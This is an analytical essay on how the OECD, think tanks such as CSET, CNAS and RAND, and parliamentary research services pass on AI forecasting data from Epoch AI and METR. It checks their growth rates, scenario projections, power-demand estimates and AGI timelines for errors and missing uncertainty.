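One of the OECD's methodological notes for the charts, *AIKoD data*, covers the organisation's own database of AI prices. OECD staff collect prices from the websites of 51 cloud providers in 11 countries and warn that restricted access, for example in China, may leave some providers out. They count every combination of six characteristics as a separate model, so one model with two input length limits counts twice. They also assign models to countries by company headquarters, while the AI Index uses the affiliations of a paper's authors, so the two intermediaries can publish different counts of French models without either making a mistake.

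The note also contains a formula for the price of a text model:

$$\text{price} = 0.75 \times \text{input price} + 0.25 \times \text{output price} \times r$$

The factor $r$ is 1 for ordinary models. For reasoning models, it should account for the reasoning tokens that customers pay for but don't see. Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and writes three hidden tokens for every visible one. Customers pay for four output tokens for every one they see, so $r$ should be 4 and the price $11.50. But the OECD defines $r$ as final output tokens divided by all output tokens, which makes it 1/4 and the price about $2.13. Under that definition, hidden reasoning lowers a model's calculated price. The staff may have calculated the prices correctly and swapped the two terms only in the note, but outsiders can't tell.

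The same database combines several benchmarks into one quality score per model. The OECD lists the benchmarks but not their weights, so outsiders cannot recalculate the score.

OECD staff warn on the *Generative AI* page that sources and methods may differ from those in OECD research, so results may vary. They argue that timely data from partners are still useful while methods for measuring AI are unsettled. That seems reasonable, but anyone who copies a chart into a briefing will probably credit the OECD and leave out the warning.

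### The status of the 2030 scenarios

Forecasting groups' data play a much larger part in the OECD's papers. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses information available up to October 2025 to set out four scenarios for AI progress: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

This is formally a working paper, and a notice at the front says it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The notice also describes working papers as preliminary results or research in progress. But the executive summary describes the scenarios as something "the OECD has developed", and most people who cite the paper will probably use that wording.

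The authors interviewed nine technical experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. They also thank nine national delegations, among them those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, for their insights. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios, and the authors refined them in response. The review's stated purpose was to validate the key uncertainties against a broader range of expert opinion. That is a sensible use of experts, but it doesn't require anyone to check each number against its source. The International AI Safety Report 2026, whose writers had given input on the paper, then drew on it, according to the OECD.

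### Epoch AI's growth rates

Hobbs and colleagues cite five growth rates for frontier models from Epoch AI's database, each as a single value without an uncertainty interval. Since 2010, parameter counts have grown by a factor of 2.4 per year and training data by a factor of 2.6, while training compute has "more than quadrupled" each year. The cost of training compute rose by a factor of 2.8 per year from 2015 to 2024, and the power used for training rose by a factor of 2.3 per year from 2011 to 2025.

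The first three rates don't fit together if they describe the same models. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for language models is that compute is proportional to parameters times data, so compute should have grown by 2.4 × 2.6 ≈ 6.2 times a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI gave the growth rate for notable models since 2010 as 4.4 times a year. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 30. The rates probably cover different groups of models, since Epoch AI does not have every figure for every model. The OECD paper calls all the models "frontier AI models", although its reference list gives the source as "Data on Notable AI Models". Epoch AI classes only a small part of the notable models as frontier models.

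Settling the question requires the version of the database that the paper used. The reference reads "accessed on 2025", without a day or month, and links to a database that Epoch AI updates daily. The same reference list gives 24 September 2025 as the access date for a leaderboard and links to archived copies of OpenAI's price list from March 2025. The paper could have done the same for Epoch AI's data, and the AI Index did give the date of its snapshot.

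A growth rate for reasoning models seems to have changed between the source and the OECD paper. The paper reproduces a chart from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) and states in the text that the compute used to train models to reason grows by "10x per year". According to the note under the chart, the tenfold increase is between two OpenAI models released four months apart, a pace that would multiply compute by 1,000 in a year.

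The OECD keeps some of the uncertainty in its sources. For example, it reports the full range of an estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on algorithmic progress, that better algorithms accounted for 5 to 40% of performance gains. It also repeats figures that had already passed through another intermediary, such as a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model, which it takes from the AI Index.

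### From one doubling time to four scenarios

METR's data enter the paper as the basis for a projection. For software tasks, the authors start from a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stays there. In the other three scenarios, each doubling takes $g$ times as long as the one before, so $n$ doublings take

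$$7 \times (1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{\,n-1}) \text{ months},$$

where $g$ is 1.3 for Progress Slows, 1 for Progress Continues and 0.9 for Progress Accelerates.

In the Progress Slows scenario, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or 43.3 months together, and raise the horizon sixteenfold to 2,192 minutes. The fifth would take another 20 months. October 2025 to June 2030 is 56 months, which leaves 12.7 months after the fourth doubling, enough for about 0.63 of the fifth. The horizon therefore ends up at 2,192 × 2^0.63 ≈ 3,400 minutes, or 57 hours; the paper gives "2 days".

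| Scenario | Doubling time | Doublings by June 2030 | Calculated horizon | Printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each 30% longer than the last | 4.6 | 57 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Always 7 months | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each 10% shorter than the last | 15.3 | about 90,000 hours | more than 1 month |

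The start date of October 2025 is an inference from the paper's cut-off for evidence, but it reproduces all four printed values if the authors rounded down. They seem to have rounded down elsewhere too. For mathematics, a plateau at twice 119 minutes would be two minutes short of four hours, but the paper gives "3 hours".

The authors made the same projection for six other kinds of task. Without a limit, some of the results would be absurd. For science questions, they start with a time horizon of 741 minutes, which doubles every 2.5 months. If that continued until June 2030, AI systems would answer questions that take a person nearly 8,000 years. The authors therefore sensibly stop at one month, beyond which they assume the time horizon "breaks down" as a useful measure. But in one box they print "1 month" where they presumably meant "more than 1 month", so AI appears slightly worse at science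 in Progress Continues than in Progress Slows.

Progress Accelerates depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% faster than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They report that the scenario would come about in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. The dates are this sensitive because doubling times that shrink by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total. With 10% off each time, infinitely many doublings fit into 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, and the horizon would become infinite in August 2031. With 30% off, they fit into about 23 months, and it would become infinite in September 2027. Where the horizon started makes almost no difference, so the dates reflect very little of the evidence on current models.

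### The 217-minute figure

In the annex on these projections, Hobbs and colleagues write that GPT-5 can complete "217-minute-long" software tasks at a 50% success rate. The table in the same annex lists 137 minutes, which matches METR's estimate of around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Someone probably misread "2h17m", the format METR uses in its report on a later OpenAI model, as 217 minutes. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but the digits match and it is the simplest explanation.

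The error did not affect the scenarios. The printed values of 4 hours for Progress Stalls and 24 days for Progress Continues fit a starting value of 137 minutes. Starting from 217 minutes would have given 7 hours and more than a month. The paper's chart of the four scenarios uses the 80% horizon, which the text correctly gives as 26 minutes.

An official who quotes the sentence, however, would overstate GPT-5's horizon by 58%, or more than four months of progress at METR's rate. In June 2026, four months after publication, the copy of the paper on the Italian site Astrid still contained the wrong figure. Even if the OECD corrects its own file, the error can keep circulating in copies like this one.

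The correct figure has a smaller problem with its source. The note under the table cites a METR post of 14 July 2025, but METR added GPT-5 to its results only on 6 August. Either METR updated the post later or the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps METR's report on GPT-5, which is cited under a nearby chart.

### What the printed task lengths leave out

The "24 days" in Progress Continues are days of 24 hours. METR measures working time, so 585 hours are 73 eight-hour days, or about three and a half months of full-time work. The paper's "month" is likewise 43,830 minutes, which is more than four months of full-time work. An official who reads these lengths as working time, as is natural, will underestimate the projection by a factor of three.

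The success rate causes an error in the other direction. Above each list of task lengths, the authors state that systems finish such tasks more than 50% of the time. But the description of Progress Continues in the same box has AI systems completing month-long tasks "with high reliability". If the 26-minute horizon for 80% success also doubled eight times, it would reach 111 hours, less than a fifth of the 585 hours.

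The paper also leaves out METR's uncertainty about the doubling time. With the original interval of 166 to 240 days, the projected 24 days could be anywhere from 13 to 117. Uncertainty about the starting point has a smaller but still considerable effect. For the successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Eight doublings from the ends of that interval give 13 and 62 days.

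A more serious problem is that Progress Continues shows only the seven-month doubling time, although METR's March 2025 paper also discussed a faster trend, with a doubling time of about four months. Fourteen four-month doublings would fit into the same 56 months and produce a horizon of 37,000 hours instead of 585. The evidence available in October 2025 did not settle which trend was right, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a month later, fell between the two predictions and within the confidence interval of both. But Hobbs and colleagues could have shown both trends, and METR's re-estimate of January 2026 later put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which is closer to the faster one.

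New measurements soon exceeded the projection. In December 2025, six weeks before the OECD published the paper, METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, already above the level that Progress Stalls assumes until 2030. That estimate had a wide interval, so it was weak evidence against the scenario. On 20 February 2026, 17 days after publication, METR estimated a horizon of around 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a lower bound of 6. A correction on 3 March lowered the figures to about 12 and 5.3 hours. All four scenarios include at most one doubling in the first seven months, so none had the horizon above 4.6 hours by then. Even Progress Accelerates reaches 12 hours only in early 2027. METR had revised its task suite in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but the scenarios were meant to cover the plausible futures, and within three weeks of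 publication they were probably all too low, at least for software.

### Four scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios because they consider the evidence too weak to discount any of them, and because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. This choice is defensible, since a probability from nine interviews would have looked more precise than it was, and readers would have quoted it without the explanation.

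Presenting the four scenarios without weights makes it harder for policymakers to decide how much to spend on preparing for each one. Some readers will treat the scenarios as equally likely, and others will pick the one that suits their existing plans, though nothing in the paper supports either approach.

The short fourth chapter contains the paper's one hint about which outcomes the experts thought most likely. When the authors asked what performance the experts expected in 2030, the answers matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though some experts also considered a plateau or superintelligence plausible. In the executive summary, the authors write only that the experts' views "aligned" with the assessment that no scenario can be ruled out.

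The experts' expectations and the METR projection also differ in kind. The paper describes the projections as one input among many, the main ones being the literature, the observed trends and the interviews. A wrong doubling time would therefore affect the hours and days in the boxes, which are the easiest part to quote, but would not invalidate the scenarios as descriptions.

### The capability indicators

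Each scenario also has scores on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales from 1 to 5. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Level 1 represents problems that AI has solved, and level 5 represents performance that matches every aspect of the human ability.

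The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how a group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped build the scales. For each ability, they described five levels that differ in kind as well as in score. They then used benchmarks, competitions and analyses of individual systems to find the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Where no suitable test exists, as for much of creativity and social interaction, experts used their own judgement. Another 25 researchers reviewed the result in late 2024.

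This translation helps officials because "Language: level 3" is easier to understand than a dozen test names, and the scales cover abilities that have no good benchmark. The scales also have a fixed top end, whereas benchmarks become useless once models approach a perfect score. The OECD contrasts its approach with the AI Index, which it criticises for reporting benchmark results without comparing them to human abilities. This criticism is unfair to the 2026 edition, which reports scores against a human baseline, but the Index has no equivalent for abilities without a test.

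The indicators require reliability, which makes them a useful check on METR's chart. A model with a two-hour horizon would not reach a level that requires robust performance on two-hour tasks. The two measures can therefore change at very different rates without contradicting each other.

But a single digit doesn't show whether a rating rests on tests or on expert opinion, or how far the experts disagreed. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 for vision and a 3 for creativity may not mean the same thing. The steps between levels may not be equal either, yet Hobbs and colleagues treat them as equal when they subtract levels and report a change of "+2" for problem solving in Progress Continues.

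They also call these scores hypothetical and give no formula linking them to the projections. A reader can't work out why a software horizon of 24 days corresponds to level 4 in problem solving, or which level 10 days would correspond to.

The ratings used in the 2030 scenarios were already old. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, with all nine abilities at level 2 or 3, and planned the first update for early 2026. Hobbs and colleagues use the same scores as the baseline for "change from 2025" in the scenario tables, so the Progress Stalls scenario has exactly the ratings of late 2024 and a change of about zero. Yet they report elsewhere in the paper that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that the 80% time horizon rose from 2 minutes for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 26 minutes for GPT-5. Either the scales are too coarse to show such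 gains, or the experts would have raised some ratings if the OECD had asked them again.

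## How think tanks build their own projections on the data

The OECD describes possible futures and leaves governments to decide how to respond. Think tanks usually go further and make recommendations. They start from a policy question, such as whether the electricity grid can power AI, and build a model that converts a trend in computing into dollars, gigawatts or years. Most of their headline numbers are therefore derived from the original data using added assumptions, which can matter more than the data itself.

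### The cost of training, projected twice

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI estimated that the training compute of the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, examined how long this trend could last. They extended it, converted compute into dollars, and compared the cost with US gross domestic product (GDP), which they assumed would grow by 3% a year. They projected that if the price of compute stayed constant, training one leading model would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. The date would be November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

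The trend is so steep that errors in the other inputs barely move the dates. Doubling every 3.4 months is 11.5-fold growth a year, so a tenfold error in any other input shifts the result by only about eleven months. Lohn and Musser projected that, on this trend, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025, and that having ten times as many chips would only postpone that to December 2026.

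They varied prices, GDP growth and the supply of chips, but not the doubling time, on which everything else depended. But they concluded that the trend would probably slow down soon, because GPT-3 had already fallen below the trend line and a trillion-parameter model would have been a year behind it in October 2021.

Later measurements supported them. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) writes that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth in 2022 and that Epoch AI revised their estimate a year later. The last row of the table converts Epoch AI's more recent growth rate into a doubling time.

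| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest models, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 leading models, 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale models since late 2015 | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Largest models since 2015 | 7.0 months | 3.3 times |
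| Epoch AI, recent | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

CSET was right that compute could not keep growing 11.5 times a year, but its policy advice also depended on whether growth would slow to 5 times a year or to 1.2 times, and it had not shown which. Lohn and Musser told policymakers to focus on talent because they expected future progress to rest far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but massive increases followed.

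One of CSET's side calculations came surprisingly close to a later estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Before GPT-4 existed, Lohn and Musser imagined it with 17.5 trillion parameters and estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the real model, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The match was partly luck, since the real GPT-4 had about a tenth as many parameters, according to leaked reports, and CSET's cost estimate of $200 million was four times Epoch AI's estimate for the final training run.

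Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected training costs again in March 2024 with the newer numbers. The acknowledgements include an "enormous debt of gratitude" to Epoch AI's researchers, on whose analysis the report relies, and a hope that it will bring their insights to policymakers. Epoch AI's 2023 dataset of over 500 notable systems supplied the starting point, GPT-4, at $50 million, and a compute doubling time of 7.0 months. Another study gave 2.1 years (25.2 months) for the doubling of compute per dollar. Few developers publish their costs, so Scharre calculated the doubling time of cost, $D$, from the other two:

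$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{1}{7.0} - \frac{1}{25.2}, \qquad D \approx 9.7 \text{ months}.$$

If these trends continued, the largest training run in 2030 would cost about $50 billion and use 13,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Scharre assumed that private companies could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year on training, and concluded that compute could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's level by the late 2020s or early 2030s. With the same inputs, the cost of a training run would exceed US GDP in about 2037, a decade later than with CSET's inputs.

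Scharre recommends starting to build a regulatory framework now, with rules based on training compute and perhaps export controls on some trained models. The projection supports starting early fairly well, because the date of the 1,000-fold increase changes little under very different assumptions. It ranges only from about 2027 to 2029 between the two ends of the interval for compute growth.

### What the intervals leave out

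Scharre treats uncertainty more carefully than most intermediaries. He gives the interval and confidence level for each borrowed growth rate, and even the charts in the executive summary have shaded 95% bands. He also warns that the projections extend current trends and are not predictions.

Scharre is less careful in the summary, where he writes that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of roughly 1,000 in five years. Most of that fall comes from better algorithms, whose efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Varying only the doubling time across that interval, the factor could be anywhere from about 130 to 13,000. This affects the report's discussion of export controls, because how fast training gets cheaper determines how long a country without the latest chips stays behind.

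The bands also leave out Scharre's own assumptions. In a second projection, costs grow more slowly as they approach what companies can afford. The doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months every year, a number Scharre calls arbitrary. This one assumption lowers the cost of the largest training run in 2030 from $50 billion to about $4.3 billion, which is below the entire range of roughly $7 billion to $450 billion given by the 95% interval for cost growth. But the date for reaching 1,000 times GPT-4's compute slips only to about 2029 or 2030, because chips keep improving while spending grows more slowly.

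The spending limit became outdated faster than any of the data from Epoch AI. Scharre based it on companies' capital expenditure, such as Amazon's $59 billion in 2022. A year after the CNAS report, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cited plans by Microsoft to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and by Amazon's cloud division to spend more than $100 billion. Like the sums Scharre used, these pay for far more than one training run.

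Scharre writes in the introduction that the compute of leading models rose ten billionfold from 2010 to 2022 and doubles every six months. Both figures can't describe the same trend, because doubling every six months for twelve years gives a factor of about 17 million. The larger figure, which is the one a speechwriter would quote, probably compares a small model at the start with a huge one at the end, while the doubling time comes from the slope of a line through all the models.

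Epoch AI separates two kinds of uncertainty in its projection of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Its conservative, median and aggressive scenarios use different assumptions, and each has an 80% interval that covers only uncertainty in the inputs all three share. The projected number of models by 2030 ranges from tens to hundreds across the scenarios. Epoch AI says the projections will probably undercount the total as the threshold falls further behind the frontier, because less prominent models may not qualify as notable. A think tank could present its own assumptions in the same way, though its chart would be more complicated.

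### From chips to gigawatts

RAND, a large US research non-profit, projected how much electricity AI would need by extending two trends. Its 2025 report *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim, used growth in the supply of AI chips to estimate the power needs of all AI data centres, and growth in training compute to estimate those of the largest single site. In its newsletter of 11 February 2025, RAND projected that AI data centres worldwide would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, and that a single site would need 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030.

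These headline figures assume that exponential growth continues, and they come without an interval. Stating the assumption is honest, but officials can't tell from it how far off the figures might be. Going from 68 to 327 GW in three years takes growth of about 69% a year. At 50% a year, the total for 2030 would be 230 GW, and at 90% it would be 466 GW.

The nearer projection, 68 GW by the end of 2027, doesn't look exaggerated so far. Reaching it from the AI Index's figure of 29.6 GW at the end of 2025 would take growth of about 52% a year, much less than the growth in chip sales would suggest.

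RAND's projection changed slightly as others repeated it. RAND wrote that AI data centres could need 10 GW of *additional* capacity in 2025, more than the total capacity of Utah. TweakTown's article keeps the word "additional", but its headline, *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, omits it and so presents the increase as the total. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the RAND report in a footnote to its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, so the projection has also reached governments through a second international body.

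*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 68 GW figure for European readers. RAND Europe published it jointly with the Centre for Future Generations, another think tank. The report keeps the condition about chip supply but replaces RAND's comparison to California with one to Poland, whose power system has a capacity of 64.3 GW. This adapts the figure well for a new audience, because the number stays the same and a footnote gives the source of the comparison.

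RAND's later reports turned from world demand to US supply. The first was *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (van Soest, Park and colleagues, 2025). *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 22 possible locations, including 17 Department of Energy sites. For its national estimate, RAND starts with the power plants that developers plan to build and subtracts those they will probably never finish, those that replace retiring plants, and those that can't deliver power reliably. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* reports that these subtractions reduce about 300 GW of planned capacity to 82 GW, of which 33 GW is connected to the grid and 49 GW is "behind the meter", or on the customer's own site.

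An official who reads only RAND's shorter pieces could come away with a different total. In a September commentary, RAND (2025) estimated that if up to 5 percentage points more of the planned projects were completed, 26 GW would become available and net capacity would rise to about 58 GW. That implies a starting point of 32 GW, not 82. Both totals can be correct, because RAND based the commentary on data on projects waiting for a grid connection, which probably leaves out the 49 GW behind the meter.

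RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that the reforms it recommends, such as faster permits and better use of existing grid connections, could add 92 to 297 GW of capacity by 2030. RAND asks readers not to treat this range as a precise forecast. It is the sum of the low estimates (16, 65, 0 and 11 GW) and the high estimates (54, 130, 7 and 106 GW) for four groups of reforms. This method assumes that the groups don't overlap or depend on each other, but RAND's researchers write in the same brief that faster permits will achieve little while the queue for grid connections remains. The total is therefore what a government might get from doing everything at once, and someone who plans only one or two of the reforms can't assume that the separate estimates for them still apply.

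Subtracting 82 GW of supply from 327 GW of demand wouldn't measure a shortfall, because the 327 GW covers the whole world and includes existing data centres, while the 82 GW covers only additions in the United States. TechRepublic also points out that the 82 GW isn't reserved for AI.

In March 2025, all three researchers from the first RAND report joined two colleagues in answering the White House's request for comments on its planned AI strategy. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) set out the measures they considered most urgent for expanding energy capacity. The resulting AI Action Plan devoted one of its three pillars to AI and energy infrastructure. Many others had lobbied for the same thing, so this is weak evidence of RAND's influence. Negele and colleagues cite the plan as a sign that power for AI has become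 a priority in Washington, a few lines after citing RAND's forecast of how much power AI will need.

### Forecasts of forecasts

Think tanks also pass on probabilities from surveys and forecasting platforms. Negele and colleagues do so to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, which can't be determined from any dataset. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They rely mainly on two summaries of other people's forecasts, a 2023 literature review by Epoch AI and a 2025 article by the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd's article covers forecasts from AI company leaders, AI researchers, the forecasting platform Metaculus, a survey of "superforecasters", and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters.

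Epoch AI's staff divided the forecasts into two groups, weighted each forecast by their own judgement, and combined them. The results for transformative AI, a related concept, differ widely.

| Type of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit models | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Personal or group judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% |

Negele and colleagues report both rows and point out that the review predates recent advances. Few intermediaries warn readers about how old their data is. Negele and colleagues then write that the judgement-based results are broadly consistent with Todd's article. That is almost inevitable, because both summaries include Metaculus and Samotsvety, so the comparison is partly between the same forecasters. In their account of Todd, Negele and colleagues also take Samotsvety's estimate from Epoch AI's review.

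The abstract summarises all this as a plausible window "between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier", with substantial uncertainty. Even the table row with the earlier timeline leaves a 43% chance that transformative AI comes after 2050 or never, and the other row leaves 73%. Newer forecasts are earlier, so it is fair to give the 2023 numbers less weight. The authors claim only that AGI on that timescale is likely enough to plan for, but a minister's adviser who reads the abstract will probably take 2030 to 2040 to be when AGI is expected.

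To check the forecasts, Negele and colleagues ask whether a shortage of data, compute or better algorithms might stop progress first. They report that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Together these make "effective compute" grow about 15-fold a year, for which they cite an earlier publication by Juijn, one of their two lead authors. They give no intervals. Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6 times a year for compute and the interval for algorithms that Scharre quotes give a combined rate of about 8 to 29 times a year, though both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. This check draws heavily on Epoch AI's research, so it isn't fully independent of a forecast that Epoch AI helped to summarise.

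They recommend that the European Commission's president commission a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. If that happens, the figures will pass through one more intermediary before anyone acts on them.

### The same authors on both sides

Some researchers contribute to both forecasting papers and think tank reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Pilz under Georgetown University, James Sanders and Robi Rahman under Epoch AI, and Heim under both Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Pilz and Heim wrote RAND's power report in the same year. The CNAS projections rest on research published by Sevilla, Heim, Tamay Besiroglu and Ben Cottier, and Scharre had all four comment on earlier drafts.

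The best argument for this overlap is that people who built a dataset know its weaknesses. Pilz and colleagues collected data on over 700 supercomputers from company announcements, rankings and web searches. They estimate that they found only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, explain which companies and countries they probably missed, and round their extrapolations to avoid suggesting precision. Their main growth rate, for the performance of leading systems, is 2.5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. An outside analyst on a deadline would probably have copied only the 2.5. Scharre's intervals probably survived so well because the reviewers would have noticed if any were missing.

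Even experts can overgeneralize from their own data. Pilz and colleagues write in their abstract that the United States has about 75% of the computing performance *in their dataset*. In their conclusion, they write that it hosts about 75% of *global* AI supercomputer performance. They believe their sample is broadly representative, so the second claim has some basis, but it extends a finding about a small part of the world's capacity to all of it. The change occurred within the original paper, before any intermediary used the number.

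The drawback of shared authorship appears when officials look for a second opinion. Several publications estimate how much power the largest AI training run or supercomputer will need in 2030:

| Publication | Estimate for 2030 | Authors or publishers | Trend extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scaling study, 2024 | 6 GW | Epoch AI | Training compute |
| RAND's power report, 2025 | 8 GW | Pilz, Mahmood, Heim | Training compute |
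| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 9 GW | Pilz, Heim, Epoch AI staff | Power of leading supercomputers |
| Joint white paper, 2025 | 4–16 GW | EPRI and Epoch AI | Compute, chip efficiency and training time |

The first report, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examines whether training compute can keep growing about fourfold a year. The last, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), comes from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. At least two of the reports appear to share authors, although the logos of Epoch AI, RAND, Georgetown and EPRI on the covers make them look like a consensus of four institutions. Pilz and colleagues write that their 9 GW figure "matches" a 2025 estimate by Pilz and others, apparently the RAND report, so two of the authors are confirming their own earlier work.

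The match is also not very informative, because rounding alone changes the result by more than the difference between the two papers. Pilz and colleagues start with xAI's Colossus, which needed 300 MW in March 2025. If the leading system's power needs double every 13 months, as in one of their section headings, it will need 8.6 GW by June 2030. At the rounded rate of 2.0 times a year in their summary, it will need 11 GW. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in energy efficiency gives 8 GW.

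Agreement between estimates is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. If $n$ equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Four estimates with a correlation of 0.9, an illustrative value, are worth about 1.08. The real correlation here is probably somewhat lower, because the power needs of actual supercomputers are a different kind of evidence from training compute. But Pilz and colleagues used Epoch AI's list of notable models to find many of those supercomputers and Epoch AI's hardware data to estimate their power. All four estimates would also fail together if investors lost patience or if companies stopped concentrating their training at one site.

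The range from EPRI and Epoch AI, 4 to 16 GW, is more useful to a grid planner than the three single numbers, although it comes from the same circle. It includes all three numbers and shows that much uncertainty remained despite their agreement. Epoch AI also describes an uncertainty that no interval covers. Developers may not want training runs to last much longer than they do now, so they might either build bigger computers, which would raise demand for power, or accept slower growth in compute, which would lower it.

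Officials who want an independent estimate can find one. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses data from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, to project demand of about 80 GW by 2030. Negele and colleagues also cite SemiAnalysis, for an increase of about 70 GW in AI power demand by 2028, alongside RAND's 68 GW for 2027. Agreement between SemiAnalysis and RAND is stronger evidence than agreement between RAND and Epoch AI, but it is harder to examine because SemiAnalysis sells its database to subscribers and, as Pilz and colleagues complain, such firms usually don't disclose their methods or sources.

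## How government briefing services summarise the data

Unlike think tanks, the research services of parliaments and governments work for a fixed client and avoid taking sides. A busy legislator may read only the service's briefing on a subject, so they are unlikely to see a source or range that it leaves out.

### The services and their rules

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, works for the committees and members of both houses of the US Congress. It calls itself "nonpartisan shared staff" in the disclaimer on its papers, and it lists options that Congress "may consider" without recommending any. According to CRS's *ABOUT SITE & FAQs*, its reports run from several pages to more than a hundred. It also publishes a shorter format, In Focus, which the policy site PolicyRisk describes as a two-pager. In Focus papers cite most of their sources through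 links in the text.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) keeps a list of its AI products, *Artificial Intelligence*, which had 75 entries on 20 November 2026. Of these, 27 were In Focus papers, and the rest were mainly full reports, videos and legal notes. CRS sorts them under headings such as defence, elections and health care, and, judging by the titles, none is mainly about how fast AI is advancing. Forecasting data therefore appears only where it is relevant to another subject, as in the In Focus paper on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which includes a figure of $79 million for the cost of training a model.

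The Congressional Research Service updates its papers under the same number, which keeps them current but makes them harder to cite. For example, a reader who sees only "IF13217" cited in a memo can't tell which of three versions of *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) was used. One version is dated 5 May. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported on a release of 31 July, and the Congressional Research Service updated the paper again on 14 October.

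In the UK, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) mainly supports the select committees of both houses. Its best-known format, the POSTnote, is four pages long, according to the University of Plymouth. POST's *How to Write a Policy Briefing* (2020) explains that authors interview tens of experts and stakeholders for each POSTnote, and that reviewers inside and outside the office check the draft. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the head of the office decide what to include, and contributors have no veto.

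POST corrects factual errors but does not normally update a publication when its source material changes. Readers of a POSTnote therefore know which text they have, but its figures can be badly out of date. Even at METR's slower doubling time of seven months, a time horizon in a two-year-old POSTnote would be too low by a factor of about eleven.

According to UK Parliament training slides (2020), the House of Commons Library writes impartial briefings for MPs and answers their questions, so its work follows parliamentary business. Its authors and editors decide when to update a briefing. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) serves members of the European Parliament, and its publications range from "At a glance" notes of a page or two to long studies. It updates its briefings on pending EU laws as the laws advance. Its publications carry a notice that the authors, not the Parliament,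 are responsible for the content.

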